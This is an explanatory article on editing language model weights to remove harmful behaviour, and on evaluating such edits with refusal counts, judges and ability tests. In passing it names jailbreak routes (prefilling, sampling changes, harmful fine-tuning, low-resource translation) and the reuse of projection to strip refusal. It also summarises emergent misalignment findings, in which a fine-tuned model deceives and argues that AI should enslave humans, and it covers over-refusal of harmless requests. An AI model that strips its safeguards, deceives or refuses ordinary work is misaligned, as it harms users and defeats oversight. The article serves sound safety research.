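# Editing a language model's weights to remove harmful behaviour: task vectors, sparse localisation, LoRA safety adapters and representation inversion compared

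## What a weight edit is, and the four ways of making one

Weight editing means changing a large language model's behaviour by altering its weights after training has finished. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that the model uses to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry depend on them, and so does whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent to someone who asks in the right way. A developer who wants to change what a trained model does can train it further, surround it with instructions and filters, or change the weights directly.

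One saved set of weights is a checkpoint, and the usual symbol for the whole set is θ. Any edit, however someone arrived at it, then has the same form:

θ' = θ + Δ

Δ holds one change for each weight, and most of the changes may be zero. The result, θ', is a new checkpoint. The four main families of edits for removing harmful behaviour differ in where Δ comes from. It can be the scaled difference between two checkpoints, a change to a few chosen weights, the product of two small trained matrices, or a projection calculated from the existing weights.

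### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first uses a table called the embedding matrix to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

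Both kinds of block compute something from the vector they receive and add the result to it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself, and what one block adds stays there until a later block cancels it.

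A model's activations are the vectors it computes while processing a prompt. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same. A weight edit changes the activations only indirectly, by changing the weight matrices that produce them.

Some matrices matter more than others for this purpose. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list the ones that typically write to the residual stream: the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention block and the "down-projection" of each MLP block. The remaining matrices in a block read from the stream or work on what the block has read. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, write the MLP's contribution as a sum over its neurons,

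MLP output = Σⱼ aⱼ · W_down[:, j]

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and W_down[:, j] is column j of the down-projection. So each neuron has one fixed vector that it can add to the stream, and its activation sets how much of that vector goes in. Multiply the column by 1.5 and the neuron's contribution grows by half. Set the column to zero and the neuron might as well not exist.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. This idea, called the linear representation hypothesis, is important in later sections. For a unit vector v and an activation h, the number vᵀh measures how far h points along v. For a well-chosen v, that number might track whether a text is in French or whether the model is about to refuse. The hypothesis is an approximation with known exceptions. Glass and colleagues mention the days of the week, which some models represent as a circle.

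### Refusals, and how they fail

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it is given, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller, more selective dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with the responses the developer wants, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from a reference version of itself. Refusal training uses such methods to make the model decline harmful requests.

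A jailbreak is any trick that gets a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists some simple ones: starting the model's response with the opening words of a compliant answer, changing how the software picks each token, or fine-tuning on a handful of bad examples. The success of such simple tricks suggests that refusal may be fairly shallow, and that the ability to produce the harmful answer remains intact behind it. Someone editing the weights can therefore strengthen the refusal or try to damage the ability, and these are different aims even when they produce the same test score.

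Emergent misalignment is another kind of failure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the training data gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. The group's later *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), covers the effect at greater length.

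*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes losing refusals from becoming misaligned in this broad way. A model that has lost its refusals does harmful things when asked, whereas an emergently misaligned model does them unprompted. Researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training earlier usually avoided it.

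Backdoors are also possible targets for Δ. These are harmful behaviours that someone has planted through the training data and that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

### Where Δ comes from

The simplest recipe is subtraction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, take a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and call the difference a task vector:

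τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

The edit is then Δ = λτ, where the number λ sets the strength. A positive λ moves the model towards what the fine-tuning taught, and a negative λ moves it away. Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the original model and 0.62 after fine-tuning on toxic comments. The task vector's entry for that weight is 0.12, so setting λ to −0.5 gives an edited weight of 0.44, a value that no training run produced. Making this change to every weight at once is meant to give a less toxic model than the original. Both checkpoints need the same architecture because the subtraction goes weight by weight. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing values on held-out data.

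Sparse localisation leaves nearly all of Δ at zero. The editor gives each weight a score for how much the harmful behaviour depends on it, picks out the top scorers and multiplies them by some factor c. For a chosen weight Wᵢⱼ the change is

Δᵢⱼ = (c − 1)Wᵢⱼ

and for all the others it is zero. With c = 0 this is pruning, which deletes the weight, and Orgad and colleagues do exactly that to weights that support harmful answers. Chu and colleagues go the other way. They look for whole neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that help the model to refuse, and they turn those up. The unit of selection can thus be a single number, a column or a block of a matrix.

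Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to save memory. It freezes the original matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 16 or less. The constant α scales the addition, and dividing by r reduces the retuning needed when the rank changes. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model.

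A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, LoRA trains only 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. A reduces an input of 4096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4096, so the addition can respond to only 16 features of its input and change the output along only 16 directions. A safety adapter is a LoRA module (or something similar) trained to make the model behave safely. After training, adding the product BA to W gives an ordinary checkpoint that runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA restores the old matrix.

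The remaining family goes by several names, among them weight orthogonalisation and embedded steering. "Representation inversion" is a convenient label for the lot, though not a standard one. The editor begins with activations. One runs the model on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that do not, averages the activations in each group, and takes the difference between the two averages as the direction v. To remove the component of an activation h along v, one subtracts it:

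h' = h − v(vᵀh)

With v = (1, 0) and h = (3, 5), for example, h' is (0, 5). So far this is an operation on activations, and software would have to repeat it at every token. But a matrix that writes to the stream produces its output as h = Wz, where z is the input from inside the block. Substituting gives h' = (W − vvᵀW)z, and the expression in brackets is simply another matrix. One can calculate it once and save it. Glass and colleagues include a strength a, which gives the general form

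W' = W − a·vvᵀW

Setting a = 1 removes the component, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative value amplifies it. Setting a = 2 flips its sign, so the activation in the example becomes (−3, 5). If the editor changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream this way, with the same v and a = 1, nothing that enters the stream has a component along v, so the sum has none. If even one of those matrices is left unedited, it can put the component back.

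Some operations on activations are harder to convert into weight edits. Another common way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector to h, whatever h is. Glass and colleagues point out that no change to W can produce a constant, because Wz scales with z. A bias term could hold one, but Llama-style models have no biases in those places.

The families overlap. The matrix vvᵀW has rank one, so a projection edit has the same form as a rank-one LoRA update, but without training. A merged LoRA module is the difference between a fine-tuned checkpoint and its starting point, which makes it a task vector. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a direction in activation space into rank-one changes to selected components, so it belongs to two families. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) add and subtract vectors as in task arithmetic, but compute them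 from activations without a fine-tuned model. The families differ mainly in how people find Δ, and therefore in what they need before they start.

### What each family needs

| Family | Second checkpoint | Gradients | Harmful examples | Forward passes only | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Yes, fine-tuned from the same starting model | For the fine-tuning; none for the arithmetic | Yes, to make a harmful checkpoint for subtraction | No, in the standard method | The difference between the checkpoints carries the behaviour and little else, and still does when scaled or negated |
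| Sparse localisation | No | Depends on the scoring rule | Yes, usually with harmless ones for comparison | Sometimes | The behaviour depends on a few weights that other abilities can spare |
| LoRA safety adapter | No | Yes, to train the adapter | Harmful requests with safe responses | No, if training a new adapter | The change from unsafe to safe is low-rank |
| Representation inversion | No | Usually none | Yes, with contrasting examples | Usually | The behaviour varies along one or a few directions that other abilities do not need |

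Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, call a method "training-free" only if it computes no gradients for the model. Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would affect the result. Computing them takes a forward pass, which is one run of the model on a text, and then a backward pass, which needs much more memory. The pruning method of Orgad and colleagues does not qualify as training-free, even though it trains nothing, because its scores use a gradient. Other sparse methods do qualify, including those in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) and *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026). Both score weights by their size and by how active their inputs are, which requires only forward passes.

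The work behind the entry for a second checkpoint varies widely. Some people must first produce the harmful model, while someone whose fine-tuning run has just gone wrong only needs to have kept the file from before it. LoRA's requirements vary in a similar way. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who downloads a finished adapter for medicine or law, finds that it lacks refusals, and has neither its training data nor any safety data. The paper's method corrects the adapter in one pass over its weights, but it relies on a correcting network that someone else has already trained on pairs of safe and unsafe adapters.

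All four methods assume that the harmful behaviour can be separated from everything else, but they differ about where the separation lies. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change in weights during fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank". *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) adds that LoRA should do best when the new task is low-rank and the ability worth protecting is high-rank. The assumption of separability can fail for any of the methods. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove backdoors by projection. To guard against this failure, they also calculate a set of refusal directions and design their edit to leave those directions unchanged.

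### Why put the change in the weights

Some ways of controlling a model's behaviour are easier than editing its weights. Si and colleagues sort control methods by whether they act on the input, the output or the model's internals. At the input, an operator can use a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) to specify what the model should decline. This needs no access to the weights and works on a commercial service. At the output, software can shift the probabilities of the next token or have a draft rewritten, and many operators run a separate classifier that blocks bad answers. Internal methods include both weight edits and activation steering. Steering often uses the same directions as representation inversion, but it adds or removes them while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged.

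The best argument for editing the weights applies to open-weight models, which anybody can download. Users receive the weights but not the developer's system prompt or output filter, and they run steering code only if they choose to install it. The case is weaker for a company that serves a closed model through its own interface, since it controls every stage, though Glass and colleagues note that the question also matters to closed providers that let customers fine-tune.

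Weight editing also has a practical advantage over run-time methods, since a finished edit adds no computation when the model runs. Perin and colleagues stress that an edited checkpoint keeps the standard forward pass, which optimised serving software expects, whereas steering has to interrupt it. According to Kim and colleagues, run-time defences against backdoors add computation and often require a clean reference model alongside the suspect one.

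The permanence of a weight edit makes mistakes harder to correct. An operator can withdraw a bad system prompt in a minute, but can't recall a bad checkpoint that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone can also edit open weights. Glass and colleagues concede that a determined user with full access can trivially remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and someone can use the projection that removes a harmful direction to remove refusal just as easily.

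## Defining the behaviour and measuring it before the edit

Before calculating any Δ, an editor has to decide what the edit should change. "Harmful behaviour" is too vague, because it covers at least four things: toxic wording, willingness to comply with harmful requests, a general trait such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and dangerous knowledge. An edit that removes one can leave the others unchanged, and a good measure of one can be useless for another.

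### Four different targets

Insults and threats are toxic wherever they appear, and automatic filters catch many of them. But instructions for making a nerve agent can contain no toxic wording. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) compared OpenAI's moderation filter with human ratings of how far an answer complied with a harmful request. On answers that people rated above zero, the filter was off by an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly because it failed to flag them. An edit that removes a model's toxic wording may therefore not stop it from giving harmful instructions.

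Refusal training mainly affects a model's willingness to comply. Orgad and colleagues tested this willingness separately from the ability to produce harmful answers. When they pruned the weights behind harmful answers, the models could still refuse, explain why a request was harmful and tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The models could still produce harmful answers after the weights behind refusal were pruned. To find out whether a model is unable to answer or only unwilling, the tester first has to bypass refusal with a jailbreak.

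A trait can show up in conversations where nobody has asked for anything harmful. Traits are also partly separate from one another. Perin and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to suppress an "evil" trait. On prompts designed to bring the traits out, its evil score fell from 95.42 to 0.49 out of 100, but its score for hallucination (making things up) only fell from 97.53 to 93.79. Their edit against hallucination had a larger effect on the other trait, cutting the evil score to 26.22. Orgad and colleagues found that their pruning against harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, a broader kind of misbehaviour, and they had to find a different set of weights for that.

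Dangerous knowledge is the hardest of the four to remove. When the same group fine-tuned their pruned models on harmful examples, most of the ability to give harmful answers came back. Much of the underlying knowledge must have survived the pruning, although some of the recovered answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. Checking whether the knowledge is gone requires factual questions and relearning tests, because a refusal rate doesn't measure it.

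### The data

Matched pairs are examples that differ in the behaviour and, ideally, in nothing else. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses 100 of them for sycophancy. In each pair, a user asks a question while stating a mistaken belief, and one answer endorses the belief while the other corrects it. Both answers address the same topic, so subtracting one side's average activations from the other's should mostly cancel it out. But the answers also differ in truth, so the resulting direction could partly reflect truth as well as sycophancy.

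Perin and colleagues had the model write its own contrasting answers. They combined 20 questions with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, giving 100 prompts on each side, and sampled ten answers to each prompt. A judge model then scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They discarded answers that scored under 50 for coherence, answers to the encouraging prompts that scored under 50 for the trait, and answers to the discouraging prompts that scored 50 or more for the trait.

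For compliance, researchers usually use harmful requests paired with harmful responses. Orgad and colleagues took requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and had a jailbroken version of each target model answer them, so the importance scores reflect how that model writes harmful answers. To protect useful abilities while computing the edit, they also used a preservation set of harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, with anything related to safety removed. They did not prune weights that ranked high on both sets.

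A preservation set can only protect the behaviour it contains. The pruned models in this study refused more harmless questions about financial advice, borderline material that a safety filter might well exclude. Adding such questions to the preservation set might have reduced these refusals, but the experiments don't show whether it would.

The last set is held-out data, which should come from different categories of harm and preferably from a different collection. Orgad and colleagues used five categories from a separate benchmark, HEx-PHI. In a stricter test, they selected weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and measured the effect on another, such as privacy violations. They excluded requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Splitting one collection at random is a much weaker test. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making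 instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, so a random split would put near-copies on both sides.

### Counting refusals and successful attacks

The simplest way to measure compliance is to search each answer for phrases like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can greatly overstate how well an attack works. One attack, tested on three small models, translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, while a judge model that checked for specific and convincing help gave it 2.7%, the lowest. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed had just translated the request back into English.

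Phrase matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal. The list that Si and colleagues used includes the bare words "illegal" and "harmful", so a model that gives complete instructions and adds that all this is illegal could be counted as refusing. Souly and colleagues compared phrase matching with human ratings of 17 jailbreaks and found a rank correlation of −0.394, which means the jailbreaks that looked strongest by phrase matching tended to be among those people rated weaker.

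Attack success rate has a problem of its own, which is that it usually counts requests and not answers:

attack success rate = requests with at least one successful answer / all requests

The measured success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where 90 attempts raise the chance from 1% to about 60%. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. One attempt at each request produced no successes under any of their three measures. With 100 attempts at each, at an ordinary randomness setting, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 50% by the stricter judge and roughly 42% by an informal reading by hand.

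*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, calls attack success rate the most widely used metric and notes that researchers have no common definition of a successful attack. The choice of definition can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%. The minimum precaution is to use the same requests, number of attempts, sampling settings and judge before and after a weight edit.

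### Graded scores and the judges behind them

StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, scores how much help an answer gives. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.875, the average of the rescaled ratings 0.75 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a vague, unconvincing answer that isn't a refusal. Compared with human labels on 1,361 answers, the scores were only 0.012 too high on average, and their ranking of jailbreaks correlated with the human ranking at 0.846.

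That result came from a particular judge on particular attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four other safety judges against 6,642 human labels for answers obtained through several attacks. Their average accuracy was below 60% on a sample where guessing would score 50%. On some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them did not guarantee a correct label.

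This is a serious warning, but it probably overstates how bad judges are in general. People labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leaves out all the easy refusals and can't be used to estimate how much harm the judge missed. The labellers also gave credit for an attempt to comply even if the instructions wouldn't work, which is not quite what StrongREJECT is meant to measure.

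The paper's proposed correction is still worth adopting. People read a sample of the answers that the judge called harmful, find the share that really are harmful (the judge's precision), and multiply the measured rate by that share. A measured rate of 40% with a precision of 0.6 becomes 24%. The correction matters more with repeated attempts, because false alarms accumulate too. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers.

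Judges seem to be more consistent when scoring personality traits. In *PERSONA* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely agreed on these scores. They could share the same blind spots, but spotting flattery in an ordinary conversation is also easier than judging the garbled output of a jailbreak.

Trait scores depend heavily on the prompts. On plain questions, the unedited Llama model that Perin and colleagues tested had an evil score of exactly 0, which leaves nothing for an edit to reduce. Its baseline of 95.42 came from system prompts that told it to be evil, so the drop after editing shows resistance to such prompts and is little evidence of how the model behaves without them. Middling average scores in their data often combined prompts that reliably brought out the trait with prompts that hardly did, so an average of 50 does not necessarily mean that the model is mildly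 evil across prompts.

### Incoherent answers and the choice of denominator

Suppose an unedited model gives 400 answers to harmful requests, of which 100 are incoherent and 20 are coherent and harmful. The harmful rate is 20/400 = 5% of all answers, or 20/300 = 6.7% of coherent ones. After an edit, 250 of the 400 answers are incoherent and 10 are coherent and harmful. The harmful rate has halved to 2.5% of all answers, but only because fewer answers are coherent. Among coherent answers, it is still 10/150 = 6.7%.

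Reporting the three counts (all answers, coherent answers, and answers that are both coherent and harmful) avoids the confusion. Incoherence is sometimes acceptable. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in their pruned models, the models often responded to harmful requests with degenerate text, which is arguably what one wants from a model that has lost the ability to help with them. This is true only if the model still writes sensibly about everything else, so coherence must be measured separately on harmless prompts.

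The direction of the error depends on the measure. Si and colleagues tested a method that alters activations to reduce social bias. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for ordinary conversation fell from 7.5 to about 1.0, and the refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.5% to 7%. The broken model looked extremely dangerous by phrase matching, but StrongREJECT would probably have scored many of the same answers near zero.

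### Over-refusal and lost abilities

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score, so over-refusal tests such as XSTest use harmless requests that sound harmful, for example how to kill a computer process. Si and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 40% of these requests. SAGE, a prompting method, raised that rate to 100%, and raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98.5% to 100%. Some responses may have been wrongly counted as refusals, because SAGE asks the model to judge a request's safety before answering, and any judgement containing the word "harmful" would match the phrase list used to detect refusals.

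The two most common ability tests are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. An edit can lower one score far more than the other. One edit that Perin and colleagues tested as a way to reduce hallucination took Llama's MMLU score from 68.26 to 64.21, a drop many people would accept, but took its GSM8K score from 77.10 to 0.30.

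The likely reason is that software usually marks MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model never has to write a sentence, whereas GSM8K needs several lines of working. In Si and colleagues' experiments, the bias method raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU score from 0.638 to 0.722 while its conversation score fell from 8.95 to 1.8. Their unedited Llama 2 model scored 0.237 on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing among four options, so the test could barely detect damage to that model. A sensible minimum is one multiple-choice test, one test that requires working, and some open-ended conversation, all on tasks the unedited model can do.

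### What the published evaluations leave out

Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods, 22 of which aimed to reduce unsafe output or jailbreaks. Few measured side effects such as over-refusal or changes in truthfulness and bias. The papers used different safety datasets, which defined "safe" differently. HarmBench, for instance, includes copyright violations as well as dangerous instructions. Some papers measured usefulness with multiple-choice questions, while others had a judge assess open-ended answers. About half had no results for models above roughly 12 billion parameters. It makes little sense to rank methods by figures collected in such different ways, and a proper ranking requires testing the methods on the same model.

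Only one of the 27 methods in the review changes parameters, a projection method called ProFS that targets toxicity. The group left parameter editing out of their own tests of eight methods on four models because they said it mainly filters toxic content and so fell outside their focus on safety. Their results are good evidence about how measurements fail, but they don't show how well any weight edit works.

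### Choosing the strength

Nearly every edit has a setting for its strength, such as λ for a task vector or the number of weights to prune. Too little does nothing and too much wrecks the model, so the editor tries a range of values on validation data, which is separate from both the data used to compute the edit and the data for the final test. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

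| Strength | Coherent and harmful | Incoherent on harmless prompts | GSM8K | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% | 77% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1% | 76% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 2% | 75% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 9% | 61% | 9% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 48% | 12% | 4% |

A rule written down before seeing the results could be to choose the lowest harm rate at which GSM8K loses no more than 3 points, over-refusal rises by no more than 5 points and incoherence stays under 3%. That rule selects 1.0. Someone looking only at the harm column would choose 2.0, where over-refusal also improves because a model producing nonsense doesn't refuse. Without a rule set in advance, it is tempting to decide after seeing the table that a 16-point loss in maths is tolerable.

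Plotting harm against ability shows more than any single row of results. If harm falls steeply while ability hardly changes, the harmful behaviour is separable from the ability being measured. Orgad and colleagues used such curves to compare models before and after alignment training, and the aligned versions generally had the better trade-off. *Steer2Edit* plots refusal rate against average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions. However, its search ranks settings by the target behaviour on the validation set, which by itself favours stronger edits.

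Perin and colleagues had a stricter rule. They tried five strengths and kept the one that amplified the trait most while coherence stayed at 70 or above. To suppress the trait, they reversed the sign of the same edit. This avoided a second search, but the coherence limit then applied only to amplification. When they combined their edits against hallucination and sycophancy on Llama, sycophancy fell from 92.06 to 2.25, but coherence on the same prompts dropped to 62.29, below the limit of 70.

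The final test needs fresh data because the setting that scores best in a search may have done so by chance. Suppose 25 settings all have a true harm rate of 10%, and the editor measures each on a different sample of 200 prompts. The standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so the best-scoring setting will typically show a rate of about 6% despite being no better than the others. Running the chosen checkpoint once on the held-out categories, alongside the unedited model, avoids this selection bias. If the editor then adjusts the strength because the result is disappointing, the held-out set has become validation data, and the next test needs a new one.

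## Task vectors: subtracting a harmful fine-tune or adding a safe one

In task arithmetic, the strength of the edit is almost the only thing left to choose once the vector exists. Making the vector takes one fine-tuning run, and the rest is subtraction. To reduce a harmful behaviour in a model with weights θ_0, the editor takes these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on examples of the behaviour, such as toxic comments or harmful requests with compliant answers. The result is θ_harmful.
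2. Subtract the original weights to get the harm vector, τ = θ_harmful − θ_0.
3. Compute θ' = θ_0 − λτ for several positive values of λ.
4. Choose λ on validation data, then run the chosen checkpoint once on the held-out test.

All these checkpoints lie on a straight line in weight space. Setting λ = −1 gives the harmful copy, λ = 0 gives the original, and positive values move the weights past the original, away from the harmful copy.

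### The first results, in GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues tried this in 2022 on GPT-2 Large, an early text predictor with no refusal training. They fine-tuned a copy on comments rated above 0.8 out of 1 for toxicity in the Civil Comments dataset. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic ones. To check for damage, they measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, on Wikipedia articles.

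| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Gradient ascent means training the model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible. There is no limit to how badly a model can predict something, and this one lost the ability to predict any text. Its average toxicity score was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for the original model, presumably because the classifier gives middling scores to gibberish. The random vector's result shows that the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

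Fine-tuning on polite comments is the stronger of the alternatives to subtraction. It left 18 toxic texts in 1,000, compared with 8 for subtraction. That difference is only about two standard errors, so their ranking is less certain than the large drop from the original 48.

The same recipe worked on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. In its largest version, subtraction cut average accuracy on eight image tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

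Task vectors have worked less well on later language models. When Perin and colleagues used ordinary task vectors as a baseline for suppressing three traits at once, the edited model still scored 31.83 out of 100 for hallucination, compared with 0.81 when they used vectors computed from activations.

### Adding safety back to a fine-tuned model

The reverse form of the method is for a model that has lost its safeguards, which can happen by accident. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on ordinary data: general instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, programming tasks, and maths problems. They asked 550 harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The original chat model gave unsafe answers to 2.18% of the questions. Fine-tuning raised this to an average of 33.57% with LoRA and 22.16% when all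 the weights were updated.

Their repair, called RESTA, treats the fine-tuned model as a sum:

θ_ft = θ_chat + δ_task − βδ_safe

Here δ_task is the useful part of the fine-tuning, δ_safe is a safety vector, and β is the amount of safety lost. Adding γδ_safe changes the last term to −(β − γ)δ_safe, which is zero if γ = β. Because β is unknown, the group used γ = 0.5 throughout.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the result from the chat model. This gives δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_harmful, which is −τ. They didn't subtract the pre-alignment model instead because alignment training also makes models more helpful, so the difference would contain both safety and helpfulness. Adding a safety vector is therefore the same arithmetic as subtracting a harm vector, but it is applied to a different model. RESTA tries to restore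 safety the model used to have, which is arguably a more modest aim than making the original model safer than it ever was.

With RESTA, the unsafe share fell from 33.57% to 13.22% after LoRA and from 22.16% to 4.68% after full fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from the same set of 550. On HarmfulQA, a separate collection and so a fairer test, the share fell from 18.21% to 5.85% after LoRA and from 10.60% to 1.54% after full fine-tuning, almost matching the chat model's 1.53%. RESTA worked less well in Vietnamese, where the share after LoRA fell from 53.59% to 27.39%, still well above the chat model's 10.20%.

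Task scores fell slightly, by a relative average of 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. The largest drop was on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, where the LoRA model's score fell from 15.85% to 14.63%, a difference of two problems.

Before the repair, Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried DARE, which sets a random share of the fine-tuning's weight changes to zero (here 30%) and divides the rest by 0.7 to compensate. This helped a little after LoRA, lowering the 13.22% to 12.17%, but after full fine-tuning it made the HarmfulQA result slightly worse. The experiments used direct harmful questions without jailbreaks, so they show that refusals came back but not how easily a user could get around them. They also didn't test for over-refusal.

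Later repairs are designed to add less to the model. *LSSF* (2026) makes its safety vector in much the same way but keeps only a low-rank part of it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) transfers the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights and needs no harmful fine-tune.

### Why subtraction might leave everything else alone

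A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it is a little surprising that anyone can subtract toxicity without wrecking the rest. The usual explanation is weight disentanglement, a property defined by Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. Suppose D is the set of inputs that belong to the harmful task. For a single harm vector, disentanglement requires

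f(x; θ_0 − λτ) = f(x; θ_0) for every input x outside D

where f(x; θ) is the model's output on x with weights θ. In words, the edit may do anything to inputs in D and must do nothing to the others. With several task vectors, each one must affect only its own set of inputs, and the sets must not overlap.

An approximation shows what this demands of τ. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ_0 − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) − λτᵀ∇f(x; θ_0)

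Here ∇f is the gradient of the output on x. The edit doesn't change that output when τᵀ∇f is zero. The simplest way to meet this condition is for τ to change only weights that the output on x is insensitive to.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement in CLIP by applying two task vectors together and counting how often the second changed the model's answers on the first one's task. These changes were rare close to the original weights and became more common once the scaling factors went above 1. They found no disentanglement in randomly initialised networks, so it seems to come from pre-training.

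CLIP's fine-tuning did not stay in the range where the linear approximation holds. Enforcing linearity, by fine-tuning the approximation instead of the network, improved subtraction. In the largest CLIP model, accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary task vectors, at the same ImageNet accuracy of 72.5%.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove, within the linear approximation, that weight disentanglement holds if different tasks rely on entirely separate internal features. They say this is rare in practice because tasks share features. As indirect evidence of approximate separation, they report that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly perpendicular to one another. This is weak evidence, since random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular too. They propose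 adding a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the columns of each weight change perpendicular, which improved several task-arithmetic methods in their experiments.

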